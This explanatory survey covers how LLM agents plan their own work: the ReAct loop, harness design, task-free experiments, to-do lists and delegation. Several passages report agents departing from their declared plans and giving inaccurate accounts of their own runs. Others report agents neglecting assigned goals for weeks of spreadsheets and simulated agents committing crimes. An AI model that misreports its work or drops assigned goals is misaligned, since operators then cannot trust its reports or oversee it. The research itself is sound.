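# How LLM agents from different model families plan their own work

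## What an agent decides when it plans its own work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text it is given, for example by answering a question, and then stops. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Much of what researchers know about agents comes from programming, where every command leaves a record and a test can show whether the result works.

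A person can write out an agent's steps in advance, a programmer can build them into the software, or the model can work them out as it goes. Planning is self-directed when the model works out the steps because nobody else has. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, both from 2023, were the first widely known agents that wrote their own task lists.

### The loop and the software around it

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop the form that many agents still have, in which reasoning, action and observation alternate. Before each step the model receives a context, the record of everything it has seen and done so far:

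c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here o stands for an observation and a for an action. The model picks the next action, a_t, from that context. ReAct added another kind of action, the thought, which is a passage of plain language that changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It is added to the context, where the model reads it at the next step. The model can use a thought to split a goal into parts, track progress, or change course after an unexpected result. A plan in such an agent is therefore just more text in the context. The model rereads it at every step along with file contents and error messages, and nothing else makes the agent follow it.

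Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions for answering questions: search Wikipedia for a subject, look up a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer. The model decided when to finish, but in one variant the software switched to another method if the model had not answered after five or seven steps.

Researchers disagree about what the thoughts contribute. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Yao and colleagues reported a success rate 34 percentage points above methods that learn by imitation or reinforcement, and they attributed the gain to the interplay of reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the performance to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks. This criticism doesn't refute the loop itself, but it is a reason not to assume that a written thought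 causes the action that follows it.

The harness, called the scaffold in some papers, is everything around the model. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The harnesses contain the loop, the tools the model may call, the record of the run, and usually a rule for shortening that record when it exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. The designs differ widely. Moatless Tools defines 37 kinds of action, while mini-swe-agent offers the model a single tool, the command line. SWE-agent keeps the first and most recent results and drops those in between, while mini-swe-agent drops nothing and crashes when the record gets too long. These choices directly affect planning because a model cannot choose an action that the harness does not offer, or follow a plan that the harness has cut from the record.

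### Four decisions

Planning covers four decisions: which goal to pursue, how to divide it, what order to do the parts in, and when to stop. A person, the harness or the model can make any of these decisions, and in working systems the same one rarely makes all four.

A person normally sets the goal, but whoever wrote the harness often decides how the work is divided. In Agentless, one of the 13 agents Rombaut examined, the programmers fixed ten stages in advance, and the model answers separate questions at set points without choosing what comes next. In Prometheus, the model picks its tools within a stage, but the harness moves it from stage to stage on conditions such as whether the bug has been reproduced. In Aider, the user chooses which files the model sees and starts each round of editing. In nine of the 13 agents, the model chooses both which tools to use and how to explore.

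Usually, either the model or the harness can end a run. In the seven agents that rely mainly on a plain ReAct loop, the run ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the budget runs out. The step count alone therefore does not show whether an agent that stopped after twenty steps judged the work complete or hit a limit.

### One bug report, three assignments

Suppose a user of a calendar program reports that events starting at midnight appear on the wrong day. The program's owner passes the report to a coding agent with access to the code and a command line.

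The owner might spell out every step: find the code responsible, write a test that fails because of the bug, change the code, run the test again, submit. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, treat this sequence of navigation, reproduction, patching and validation as the standard plan, since several existing harnesses put some form of it in their prompts. A person has made all four decisions here, but only on paper. As Liu and colleagues point out, a plan in a prompt is advice that nothing enforces. They show three runs of SWE-agent under the same instructions:

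- One run opened the faulty file, wrote and ran a test, patched the code, tested more broadly, patched again for unusual cases, retested and submitted a working fix.
- Another spent its first four steps on reproducing the bug before it had read the code, and its patch failed.
- The last read the code, changed it and submitted without a test at any point, and that patch failed too.

Three chosen examples cannot show that the departures caused the failures, but Liu and colleagues found across their larger set of runs that the agent complied more closely in those where it resolved the issue. The agent can't choose the order only when the harness fixes it in code, as Agentless does.

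Now suppose the owner forwards the report with only a request to fix it. A person still sets the goal, but the model has to decide how much code to read, whether to reproduce the bug before changing anything, and whether one passing test is enough to stop. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting the plan from the prompt. The agents fell back on workflows they had learned in training, which overlapped with the standard plan to varying degrees, and they resolved fewer issues. So an agent given only a goal starts with habits from training, and models with different training may well have different habits.

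The owner might also hand over the code and the tools without a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) reports task-free experiments whose prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want." The calendar agent might find the bug report and fix the fault, tidy the documentation, or ignore the program and write an essay. The model now chooses its own goal, but it may not choose when to stop. Szeider's harness started a new cycle whenever the model finished one, and ended every run after ten cycles.

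### Stated and enacted plans

An agent's stated plan is the set of steps it writes down, before it starts or along the way. Its enacted plan is the steps it takes. An observer reads the enacted plan from the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of actions and results in one run. A run is one complete execution from a fixed starting point. If the calendar agent announces that it will run the whole test suite and then runs a single test, its stated plan includes the whole suite, but its enacted plan includes only that test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also separates the record of a run from its outcome. For example, a booking agent can end with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

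Agents often depart from the plans they state. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans, then gave each plan to an ordinary ReAct loop. They counted a run as faithful only if it carried out every step they could check in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. Depending on the model, 12% to 25% of runs were faithful on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, and 42% to 68% were on WebArena, which tests web browsing. Runs with long plans were generally faithful less often than runs with short ones.

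This test is strict because an agent fails it even if it only drops one unnecessary step or changes its plan for a good reason after reading the code. A low figure means that the stated plan poorly predicts what the agent does in the run, but it doesn't show whether the work is good.

Agents' descriptions of their own conduct have a similar weakness. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared what coding agents wrote about their runs with what they did, and scored the precision of their accounts. GPT-4 scored 0.80, compared with 0.71 for shuffled accounts, so its descriptions carried some information about the run. Claude 4 scored 0.50, slightly below the 0.54 for shuffled accounts. Oderinwale therefore identifies agents by their trajectories, not by their statements. For comparing how agents plan, too, the steps they take are better evidence than the plans they state.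 The stated plans are useful mainly for measuring how far they differ from those steps.

### What a test measures

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok or Qwen. Models in the same family can differ a good deal. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) compared successive GPT models in the same harness on the same 110 tasks, and the average number of actions fell from 24.4 for GPT-5.4 to 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

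Every test measures a configuration, which is one model with one harness, one prompt and one set of settings, rather than a model family or a model alone. The settings include reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before and between actions, and sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. Badertdinov and Golubev call much the same thing an agent stack, and they count one model in two harnesses as two stacks.

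Temperature works as follows. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each position it computes a score z_i for every candidate token i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 a model gives "read" a probability of 0.75 and "test" a probability of 0.25 as the first word of its next action. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.10, and at T = 2 they become 0.63 and 0.37. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1. One different word early in a run can lead the agent to open a different file and change everything it does afterward, so a low temperature tends to make repeated runs more alike. Runs can still differ, because small rounding differences in the computation can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

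Temperature matters to any claim that one model plans more consistently than another. Szeider set six models to four different temperatures between them, from 0.0 for GPT-5 and Grok 4 to 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Strictly, his results show differences among configurations rather than among models alone.

### Why success rates are not enough

A success rate may show almost none of these decisions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both fixed one bug in all five runs, but Badertdinov and Golubev counted an average of 62.4 actions for Opus and 15.0 for Sol. An operator would therefore have about four times as many actions to check with Opus.

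The same authors note that agents now work for longer and take more actions without human intervention. A supervisor who approves each command can catch an odd choice as it happens. When an agent works alone, nobody watches it choose its subtasks, their order and when to stop, so its operator must either know beforehand what it tends to choose or reconstruct its choices from the trajectory.

Comparing how models plan their own work involves finding out what an agent pursues when nobody gives it a task, how it divides the work when it has a goal, and how closely it follows that plan. It also involves measuring how much trajectories vary when the same configuration repeats the same task, and whether models from different families differ by more than that on the same tasks. If they do, the next question is whether the difference comes from training, the harness, the prompt or reasoning effort.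 A further question is how far an agent's planning the same way every time helps a person predict, redirect, limit or stop it.

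## Running an agent with no assigned task

In a task-free run, the model chooses the goal as well as the steps, so habits from training should be easier to see than when a user has asked for a bug fix. Operators also benefit from knowing what an agent will do next when it finishes early, meets an ambiguous request or gets stuck on an error. Szeider argues that its behavior without a task helps predict this, but that is still a hypothesis because his agents were never given a task.

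Even when experimenters assign no task, they still choose the wording of the prompt, the tools available, and what the model sees after its first answer. These choices have differed widely between experiments, and the same model has behaved differently as a result.

### Szeider's experiment

Szeider removed the task and the stopping condition from the ReAct loop. His harness, ContReAct (continuous reasoning and acting), feeds the text that the model produces in one cycle into the next as input. Unless a tool returns something new, the agent has only its own earlier writing to respond to. Szeider later devoted a separate paper, *ContReAct* (2026), to the architecture.

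Each agent had two tools. One stored notes that lasted from cycle to cycle, and the other sent messages to the operator. Szeider explains in his March 2026 lecture, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, that the operator replied only when the agent wrote first. The agents had no internet access and could not run code, so they could build things only in writing. The system prompt told them they had no external task, but it also mentioned exploration.

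Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns, which usually appeared in the first or second cycle:

- *Systematic production*: the agent gives itself a project and works on it over several cycles.
- *Methodological self-inquiry*: the agent treats itself as the subject of an experiment. It forms a hypothesis, such as whether it can predict its own next action, and tries to test it.
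- *Recursive conceptualization*: the agent writes philosophy about its own nature, often with terms it has coined.

| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The project runs contain many version numbers, requirements and next steps. GPT-5 wrote itself a schedule with a daily time budget, and the OpenAI models produced spreadsheet templates, data formats and daily routines. One o3 run worked on ant-colony routing, a method that finds short paths through a network by imitating the trails ants leave. These agents logged tool errors for later and kept working, and they changed subjects when they had exhausted one.

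Agents in the systematic production group also sent the operator few messages. Szeider counted an average of 1.3 per run, and only 0.7 for o3, compared with 6.8 for self-inquiry and 6.1 for recursive conceptualization. The systematic production runs contained about 10,000 characters of written reflection, less than half as much as the others.

An Opus run shows how an agent can move from one topic to the next without a project. In its first cycle, the agent remarked that it was both the experiment and the experimenter, and planned to study the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. Over the next few cycles, it applied the puzzle to itself and concluded that its identity was more like a process than an object. This led it to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a few simple rules produce complicated patterns, and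 then to Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof.

Here the operator challenged the connection the agent had drawn. The agent admitted a tendency toward "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories instead. Over cycles 5 to 7 it worked through a theory of consciousness, then creativity, then chaos theory. Near the end it called its exchange with the operator a game and asked how to win. The operator answered that the game was not infinite, "since I'm mortal," and the agent ended by reflecting on how limited time gives things meaning.

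The agent chose its first topic and most of the later ones, but the operator prompted two of the largest changes of direction in the run. A different reply to either message could have changed the second half of the run.

Szeider also reports that no agent in any of the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running beyond its session. Because the agents were isolated, this is weak evidence about what the same models would do with a real computer, although they could still have asked the operator for more capabilities.

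### The claim that models choose deterministically

Szeider writes that some models adopt a single pattern "deterministically." Three runs can't establish that, since a model that chose projects in only 70% of runs would have about a one-in-three chance of choosing them in all three.

The evidence for a difference between OpenAI's models and the others is stronger. All six OpenAI runs were among the seven project runs. If those seven had been spread at random among the 18 runs, they would include all six OpenAI runs in about one of every 2,650 experiments. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because nobody had predicted the grouping by developer in advance, but chance is still a poor explanation for the result.

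The settings complicate any claim about the models themselves. In the earlier example, a model at temperature 1 was three times as likely to begin its next action with "read" as with "test." At a temperature of 0.2, which Szeider used for both Claude models, the ratio becomes

3^(1/0.2) = 3^5 = 243 to 1.

At a temperature this low, a model rarely picks anything but its most likely next token, so the similarity of the three Opus runs may partly reflect the setting. Temperature doesn't explain everything, because Grok 4 ran at zero and varied more than any other model. Small rounding differences or different replies from the operator could have made its runs diverge early on. The models also had different output token limits, which makes the comparison of how much they reflected less reliable.

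It is also unclear how much Grok varied. One run analyzed philosophical systems, another experimented with creativity, and the third built a framework for simulating emotions. Szeider counts the emotion framework as a project but notes that it had philosophical undertones. Classifying it as philosophical instead would make Grok look less varied and the experiment's overall pattern clearer.

Szeider later checked the sorting by having six models read the transcripts and assign each run to a pattern. The models matched his label in 97.6% of cases for systematic production, 85.7% for recursive conceptualization and 45.8% for self-inquiry. With six raters, those percentages correspond to 41 of 42 judgments, 36 of 42 and 11 of 24. The figures measure how recognizable the patterns are, not whether a reader can tell which model wrote a transcript.

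He also reports a figure for agreement among the raters, Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of rater pairs that agree and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Szeider's kappa was 0.65. If the raters used the three labels about as often as he did, they would agree by chance about 35% of the time, and this kappa would mean that they agreed about 77% of the time.

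Most of the difficulty in classifying the runs comes from self-inquiry, which the raters often confused with recursive conceptualization. Merging the two would leave one category for agents that build things and another for agents that write about themselves. Five of the six models would then fall into the same category in all three runs, and only Grok would be mixed. This would make the models look more consistent, but runs are also more likely to match when the categories are broader.

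The three-pattern account held up less well when Szeider ran the six models another 18 times with messaging to the operator disabled. Self-inquiry disappeared, and the models that had shown it fell into one of the other two patterns. He concludes that self-inquiry needs a conversation to sustain it. Only four of the earlier runs had shown self-inquiry, so the result could still be due to chance. If messaging made no difference, all four would be among the runs with messaging about 5% of the time. But the result fits the Opus run, where the operator's replies changed the subject twice.

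In his lecture, Szeider still calls the behavior "stable and model-specific," and he omits Grok from the models listed under each pattern. This makes the patterns look more closely tied to particular models than they were. He also quotes Claude Haiku, which was not among the six models, so that quotation can't come from the 18 runs.

The lecture adds a study of whether agents' self-reports are reliable. Szeider gave four newer models an impossible task, in which the harness rejected every submission with a new requirement, and had them rate how unpleasant the situation was from 1 to 7 with each tool call. Half of the 80 runs included a tool that supposedly cleared internal buffers and restored equilibrium. It only returned a reassuring sentence, yet ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after agents used it. A neutral status check had little effect. Szeider's models also disagreed widely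 when they rated machine experience in the task-free transcripts. An agent's account of why it took up a topic is therefore poor evidence about the cause.

### Other agents left alone

If a model has a default behavior when it has no task, that behavior should also appear in harnesses other than Szeider's. GPT-5's largely does, but Claude's behavior is less consistent across harnesses.

In *Does AI Get Bored?*, Kellogg (2025) told a range of models that they had "10 hours" and nothing to do. His harness measured time by how much text the model had produced. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, for example, a model that had written 30,000 would be told it had 7 hours left. This countdown was the only reply the model got. In some versions, Kellogg also offered tools for drawing, searching the web or jumping forward and backward in the simulated time.

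Most models fell at some point into what Kellogg calls collapse, a long series of nearly identical messages. DeepSeek V3 kept asking what the countdown was for and whether it could help. GPT-5 did much better. In one conversation it invented a programming language, wrote a five-part story and practiced memory exercises, switching among them according to a plan it kept to throughout. Kellogg says not all of its other conversations were this good, but it generally made a plan and followed it.

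Claude Opus 4.1 showed the opposite pattern. In Szeider's harness, it sustained ten cycles of philosophy in every run. In Kellogg's, it tended to open with something profound and then quickly start repeating itself, mostly about what the user might need. The two harnesses gave it very different material to work with, since Szeider's agents could reread their own notes and write to a person who argued back, while Kellogg's had only a clock.

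Kellogg's results also give reason not to generalize from one model to its family. GPT-5 nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5, was stuck in repetition most of the time, though it sometimes wrote stories. GPT-4o also fell into repetition. Any tendency to organize free time into projects therefore applies to only some of OpenAI's models. Kellogg suspects that training for agentic work makes the difference, but he doesn't report the number of conversations per model, so his comparisons are impressions.

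The most striking claim of consistency is in *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, by the engineer changkun, who gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a clean computer and told them to decide for themselves what to do. After finishing each goal, the agent restarted, looked at what it had left behind and chose another, for 42 iterations. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, and Codex built a to-do app, the standard exercise in programming tutorials.

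changkun then started over several times with a new machine and an empty context. Each time, he reports, Claude built the Game of Life and Codex built a to-do app. The details changed, and Claude wrote its version sometimes in Python and occasionally in C or Go, but the theme stayed the same. This is a much narrower match than Szeider's, since "builds the Game of Life" allows far fewer outcomes than "writes about its own nature." But changkun doesn't say how many restarts there were, and he tested each model inside its own arrangement of prompt and software. The claim would be easy to check with a stated number of runs.

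The Game of Life also came up in the Opus run that Szeider describes, where the agent could only write about it. One case is not enough to establish a shared preference, but it suggests caution about the categories, because with a computer the agent might have programmed the game, and Szeider might then have counted the run as a project.

A much smaller model gave duller results. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) ran Qwen3-4B, an open Alibaba model with about four billion parameters, in a ReAct loop with an added step where it proposed its own task. It could read, write and list files, run code, and keep a file of notes between runs. Given no task, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. It solved these tasks well. Nachkov and colleagues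 point out that such tasks are common in training data, which is also the obvious explanation for Codex's to-do app.

Qwen often chose the same task again in the next run, partly because it had not recorded doing the task or had recorded the result without naming the task. An observer who saw only the list of programs could easily take the repetition for a strong preference.

### Longer runs and shared worlds

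Agents that run for weeks build up a history that can matter more than the model. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) kept six agents running for about twelve weeks with internet access, long-term memory, online accounts and a budget. Nobody assigned them daily work, but the harness gave them a purpose of sorts by treating any agent that spent its whole budget as dead.

Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4, a smaller Google model that the team ran locally. The two Claude agents shared a model but took up quite different work once they had separate memories and separate descriptions of themselves. Each agent could rewrite these, and the harness fed them back to it each time it woke. The agent called sami wrote a blog and essays, and later sold a collection of them to a stranger for $5, while uro composed more than a thousand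 pieces of music.

Masumori and colleagues measured how distinct the agents became. They converted each piece of self-directed output into a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculated a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

In this formula, a is the average distance from one piece of output to the same agent's other output, and b is the average distance to the output of the most similar other agent. A score near 0 means the agents overlap, and a higher score means each keeps to its own subjects. The average score was close to 0 in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. In the group chat, it stayed near 0 throughout because the agents wrote alike there.

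This is good evidence that the agents diverged, but little evidence of how models differ. The score pools six agents running on four models, two with two agents each and two with only one. Comparing families would require several agents on every model, ideally starting with identical memories.

None of the agents earned enough to cover its costs before the initial $600 ran out, and the team eventually gave each one $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that can solve an assigned problem is markedly weaker at finding problems worth solving for its own survival. They also blame the environment, where sign-up forms, phone verification and CAPTCHAs keep agents out of most ways of earning money.

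The AI Village is a public experiment, run by the group AI Digest, in which agents from several developers work side by side. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and all of them share a group chat, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The organizers normally assign a goal, but in some weeks they have let the agents choose what to do. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* summarizes one such week, which AI Digest's timeline dates from August 25, 2025. Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an eight-article newsletter, and Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document faults in the platform. A Claude model wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

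The agents spent much of the week on the supposed faults, most of which were probably their own mistakes. When agents can read each other's plans, one agent's choice can spread to all of them, and ten agents pursuing the same idea are closer to one observation than to ten. Some habits persist even when agents have an assigned goal. In its review of 2025, the AI Village team calls GPT-5 and o3 notorious for neglecting assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. This resembles the project runs in Szeider's experiment, even though the AI Village agents used a different harness with a real computer.

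News coverage has paid more attention to a simulation by the startup Emergence AI. Angelo (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company ran five simulated societies for up to 15 days, and that Claude's was the safest while Grok's committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. According to DigiconAsia, each town had ten agents. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each ran one town, and the fifth used a mixture of models. The agents had a society to run, so they were not without a task. The ten agents in a town also influenced one another, so an early crime could have set off many of the later ones. Each model ran only one town by itself, so it is unclear how much Grok's result would change if the simulation were repeated. The models also came from different tiers within their families.

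Developers run their own open-ended tests, though mostly as conversations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model, includes one in which two copies of the model talk to each other without a set topic. According to hugobowne in *Section 7*, 55% of these conversations ended in circular discussion of the inability to conclude. A rate like this is more useful than a label such as "philosophical" because it shows that the other 45% ended differently. Since these conversations don't involve tools or files, they show more about how the model handles an ending than about how it plans work.

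### Choices that shape the result

The designer of a task-free test must decide what the prompt says, which tools the agent gets, how long it runs and who replies to the agent. Any of these decisions can produce a pattern that looks like the agent's own tendency.

**Prompt wording.** Even "explore freely" suggests what to do. In its first cycle, the Opus agent wrote that its purpose was to explore freely, treating the permission as an assignment. Nachkov and colleagues found that Qwen looked through its files only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. AI Digest, which organizes the AI Village, steered its agents more openly. Before one free-choice week, it ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug reports, which the agents had been producing in quantity. Its message for the week of December 8 asked them not to continue their earlier work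 (AI Digest, 2025). Such instructions make the agents more interesting to watch, but they remove the habits a researcher would want to count.

OpenLife had the largest change of wording. Its original prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals. In late April, Masumori and colleagues replaced this with a description of the agent as artificial life "living in the real world," and changed the role labels in its records from Assistant and User to Self and Other. Spontaneous messages, defined as those sent when nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes, then rose steeply. The authors accept that the new wording plausibly drove much of the change and that they can't separate its effect from anything the agents developed on their own.

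A sentence in the prompt can change what an agent works on even if it names no topic. changkun repeated his Claude experiment from the same starting point with one added guideline, to spend about 80% of the effort on improving existing work and 20% on exploring. Claude had kept adding shallow features to its life simulator without the guideline, but with it went deeper into the mathematics of cellular automata, the class of systems that includes the Game of Life. This is only one comparison, but it is easy to repeat. A tester should write several versions of the no-task prompt, only some of which mention exploration, and run every model on each version. A pattern that appears under only one wording should be attributed to that wording.

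**Tools.** An agent will write if it has a notebook and will probably program if it has a command line, so a tester comparing models needs to give them the same tools. The tool descriptions must also be the same, because they matter as much as the functions. After several models were quick to use Kellogg's time-travel tool, he added "Be careful!" to its description. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models then mentioned the warning in their reasoning and avoided the tool, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, used it by their second or third message. This shows a difference in how the models respond to a warning. Tool results can also affect behavior. Szeider's placebo tool returned a sentence with no information about the task, and this changed what the agents wrote next.

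An agent may not use the tools it is given. Kellogg's models seemed more inventive when tools were available, yet they mostly didn't use them. When they did search the web, they were often looking for something for the user to read. A tester should therefore record which tools the model called as well as which it had, and include at least one condition with no tools beyond the notebook.

Ten cycles are enough to see what a model does first, but may not be enough to see whether it keeps going. Opus 4.1 looked thoughtful at the beginning of Kellogg's conversations and repetitive later, so a tester who stopped early would have missed the repetition. After 42 rounds, both of changkun's agents had produced code that nobody could maintain. Claude had put everything into a single file tens of thousands of lines long, and Codex had introduced dependencies too soon and become tangled in them.

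Memory also has more influence in longer runs. Qwen repeated tasks largely because of what it failed to write down, and Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they encouraged it to store each task with the action and the outcome. To study the model itself, a tester should start every run with an empty memory. Tests of a deployed agent should keep the memory system it will use. In either case, it helps to report the first choice separately from what came later, because chance events during the run have had the least time to affect it.

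The harness also has to let the agent stop. Szeider's harness always started a new cycle, and Kellogg's kept reporting the time left, so neither could show whether a model would prefer to do nothing. OpenLife came closer to showing this because its agents could eventually change how often they woke up, although a limited budget gave them a reason to sleep. A simple fix is to give the agent a tool that ends the run, with a neutral description and no penalty for using it.

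An operator who replies thoughtfully to an agent helps shape what it does in the run. In Szeider's experiments, o3 agents sent fewer than one message per run on average, while agents in the self-inquiry runs sent almost seven and so got far more outside input. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from how much the operator contributed.

Kellogg avoided this by sending every model the same kind of message, but a message from the user seems to have encouraged the models to look after the user. Turning messaging off, as Szeider did in his additional runs, removes the influence but also prevents the tester from seeing whether the agent asks for anything. A reasonable compromise is to keep the tool and have it return one fixed acknowledgment, such as "Message received," to every agent. The tester can then count and read the messages, and no agent gets a new idea from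 the reply.

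## How agents break an assigned goal into steps

An agent given a goal must still decide how to divide the work, what order to do the parts in and when to stop. It can choose steps one at a time, write a full plan first, keep a to-do list and revise it, or hand parts of the work to other agents. Many agents combine these methods. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 coding agents he studied combined at least two basic kinds of loop, such as a ReAct loop inside a larger cycle of repeated attempts.

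### One step at a time

A plain ReAct loop doesn't require a written plan. The harness fixes the available actions, the format of the model's replies and the maximum number of steps. The model decides everything else, one action at a time.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, print part of such a run. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks, without knowing how tall the blocks were. It could measure them, but the readings were noisy, and the instructions explained that repeated measurements would help. The run went like this:

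1. The model reasoned that it first needed the heights.
2. It measured each block once and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm.
3. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but that it would go ahead for now.
4. It built towers that were not the best available.

No block in the experiment was taller than 10 cm, so at least three of the readings were too high. The model wrote down the right next step but took a different one. A plain loop has no mechanism for returning an agent to a step it has skipped.

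### A full plan first

Some harnesses prompt the model for a complete list of steps before it does anything, then have the same model or another one carry out the list. The model determines the steps and their order, but the harness's developer decides in advance that planning comes first, which model executes the plan, and whether that model may change it. ReWOO is the strictest of the designs that Liu and colleagues review, since it plans every action up front. Plan-and-Act uses separate models for planning and execution.

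Suppose an agent has to fix the calendar bug and writes this plan: find the function that turns a start time into a date, write a test with an event at midnight, correct the function, and run the test. It opens the function and finds nothing wrong, because the fault is in the code that imports events from other calendars.

The harness determines what happens next. If the plan is binding, the agent still edits a function that worked. If the harness allows replanning, the model can replace the remaining steps. If the plan is only text in the context of a ReAct loop, as in the experiment by Oota and colleagues, the model can abandon it without reporting the change.

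### A to-do list that the agent revises

A harness can also provide a tool for keeping a to-do list. Its programmers usually fix the format, for example a short description and a status for each item. The model decides what goes on the list, when to change it and when an item counts as done. With the calendar bug, a run might look like this:

| Agent's action | To-do list afterward |
|---|---|
| Writes the list | Check date function (in progress); write failing test; fix code; run all tests |
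| Reads the date function and finds no fault | Check date function (done); check import code (in progress); write failing test; fix code; run all tests |
| Finds the fault in the import code and writes a test that fails | Both checks and the test (done); fix code (in progress); run all tests |
| Fixes the import code, and the new test passes | Everything done except "run all tests" |
| Submits the fix | "Run all tests" still open |

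The agent adapted its plan to what it found, but stopped with an item unfinished. The harness would prevent this only if it checked the list before accepting a submission. The model itself marks items "done", so an observer still has to compare those marks with the trajectory.

Each update to a to-do list puts the current plan back at the end of the context, which should matter most in long runs, where file contents and error messages pile up after the original plan. Liu and colleagues tested something similar by reinserting the same plan every five steps. Success rates rose for all four models they tested, and DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely. This is only indirect evidence for to-do lists, because the harness repeated a sound plan that people had written, while a model that keeps its own list may be repeating a bad plan.

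### Delegating to other agents

In delegation, one agent, the orchestrator, creates subagents and gives them parts of the job. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes a version in which the orchestrator sets each subagent's role, model, tools and starting text, and the number of subagents isn't fixed beforehand. The harness still determines what tools exist and how many steps each agent may take.

Other harnesses leave the orchestrator much less to decide. In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), it could only choose which earlier solution a new subagent should build on, not write instructions. MiniMax-M2.5 struggled even with that choice, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator and kept MiniMax-M2.5 for the subagents. This is a single remark about one model, but it suggests that a model can be good enough to do subtasks without being good at assigning them.

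Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot, can create its own subagents. The launch post on Kimi's website gives an AI researcher, a physics researcher and a fact checker as example roles. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start the two researchers, who work in parallel for 12 and 30 steps. It then uses one step to start the fact checker, who needs 10, and one more to write the answer. The agents take 55 steps altogether, but the user waits for fewer because some happen at the same time. Moonshot counts the steps that determine the waiting time:

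CriticalSteps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t)

Here t is a stage of the run, S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in that stage, and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by subagent i. The count for the example is (1 + 30) + (1 + 10) + 1 = 43. If the orchestrator divided the physics research equally between two subagents, the count would fall to 28. Dividing the AI research instead would leave it at 43, because the orchestrator would still have to wait for the physics subagent.

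### Training a model to delegate

Moonshot trained K2.5 to make these choices. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the method, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a high reward. Training changed only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its part well, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all failed. The reward had three parts:

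r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot added r_parallel, a reward for creating subagents, because orchestrators tended to fall back on doing everything themselves, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduced the weights on these two rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that by the end the total reward depended only on the final result.

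The training tasks also favored delegation. They involved searching many independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, and a single agent would have had trouble finishing them within its limits. The prompts never included an instruction to work in parallel. Parallel work and accuracy both increased during training.

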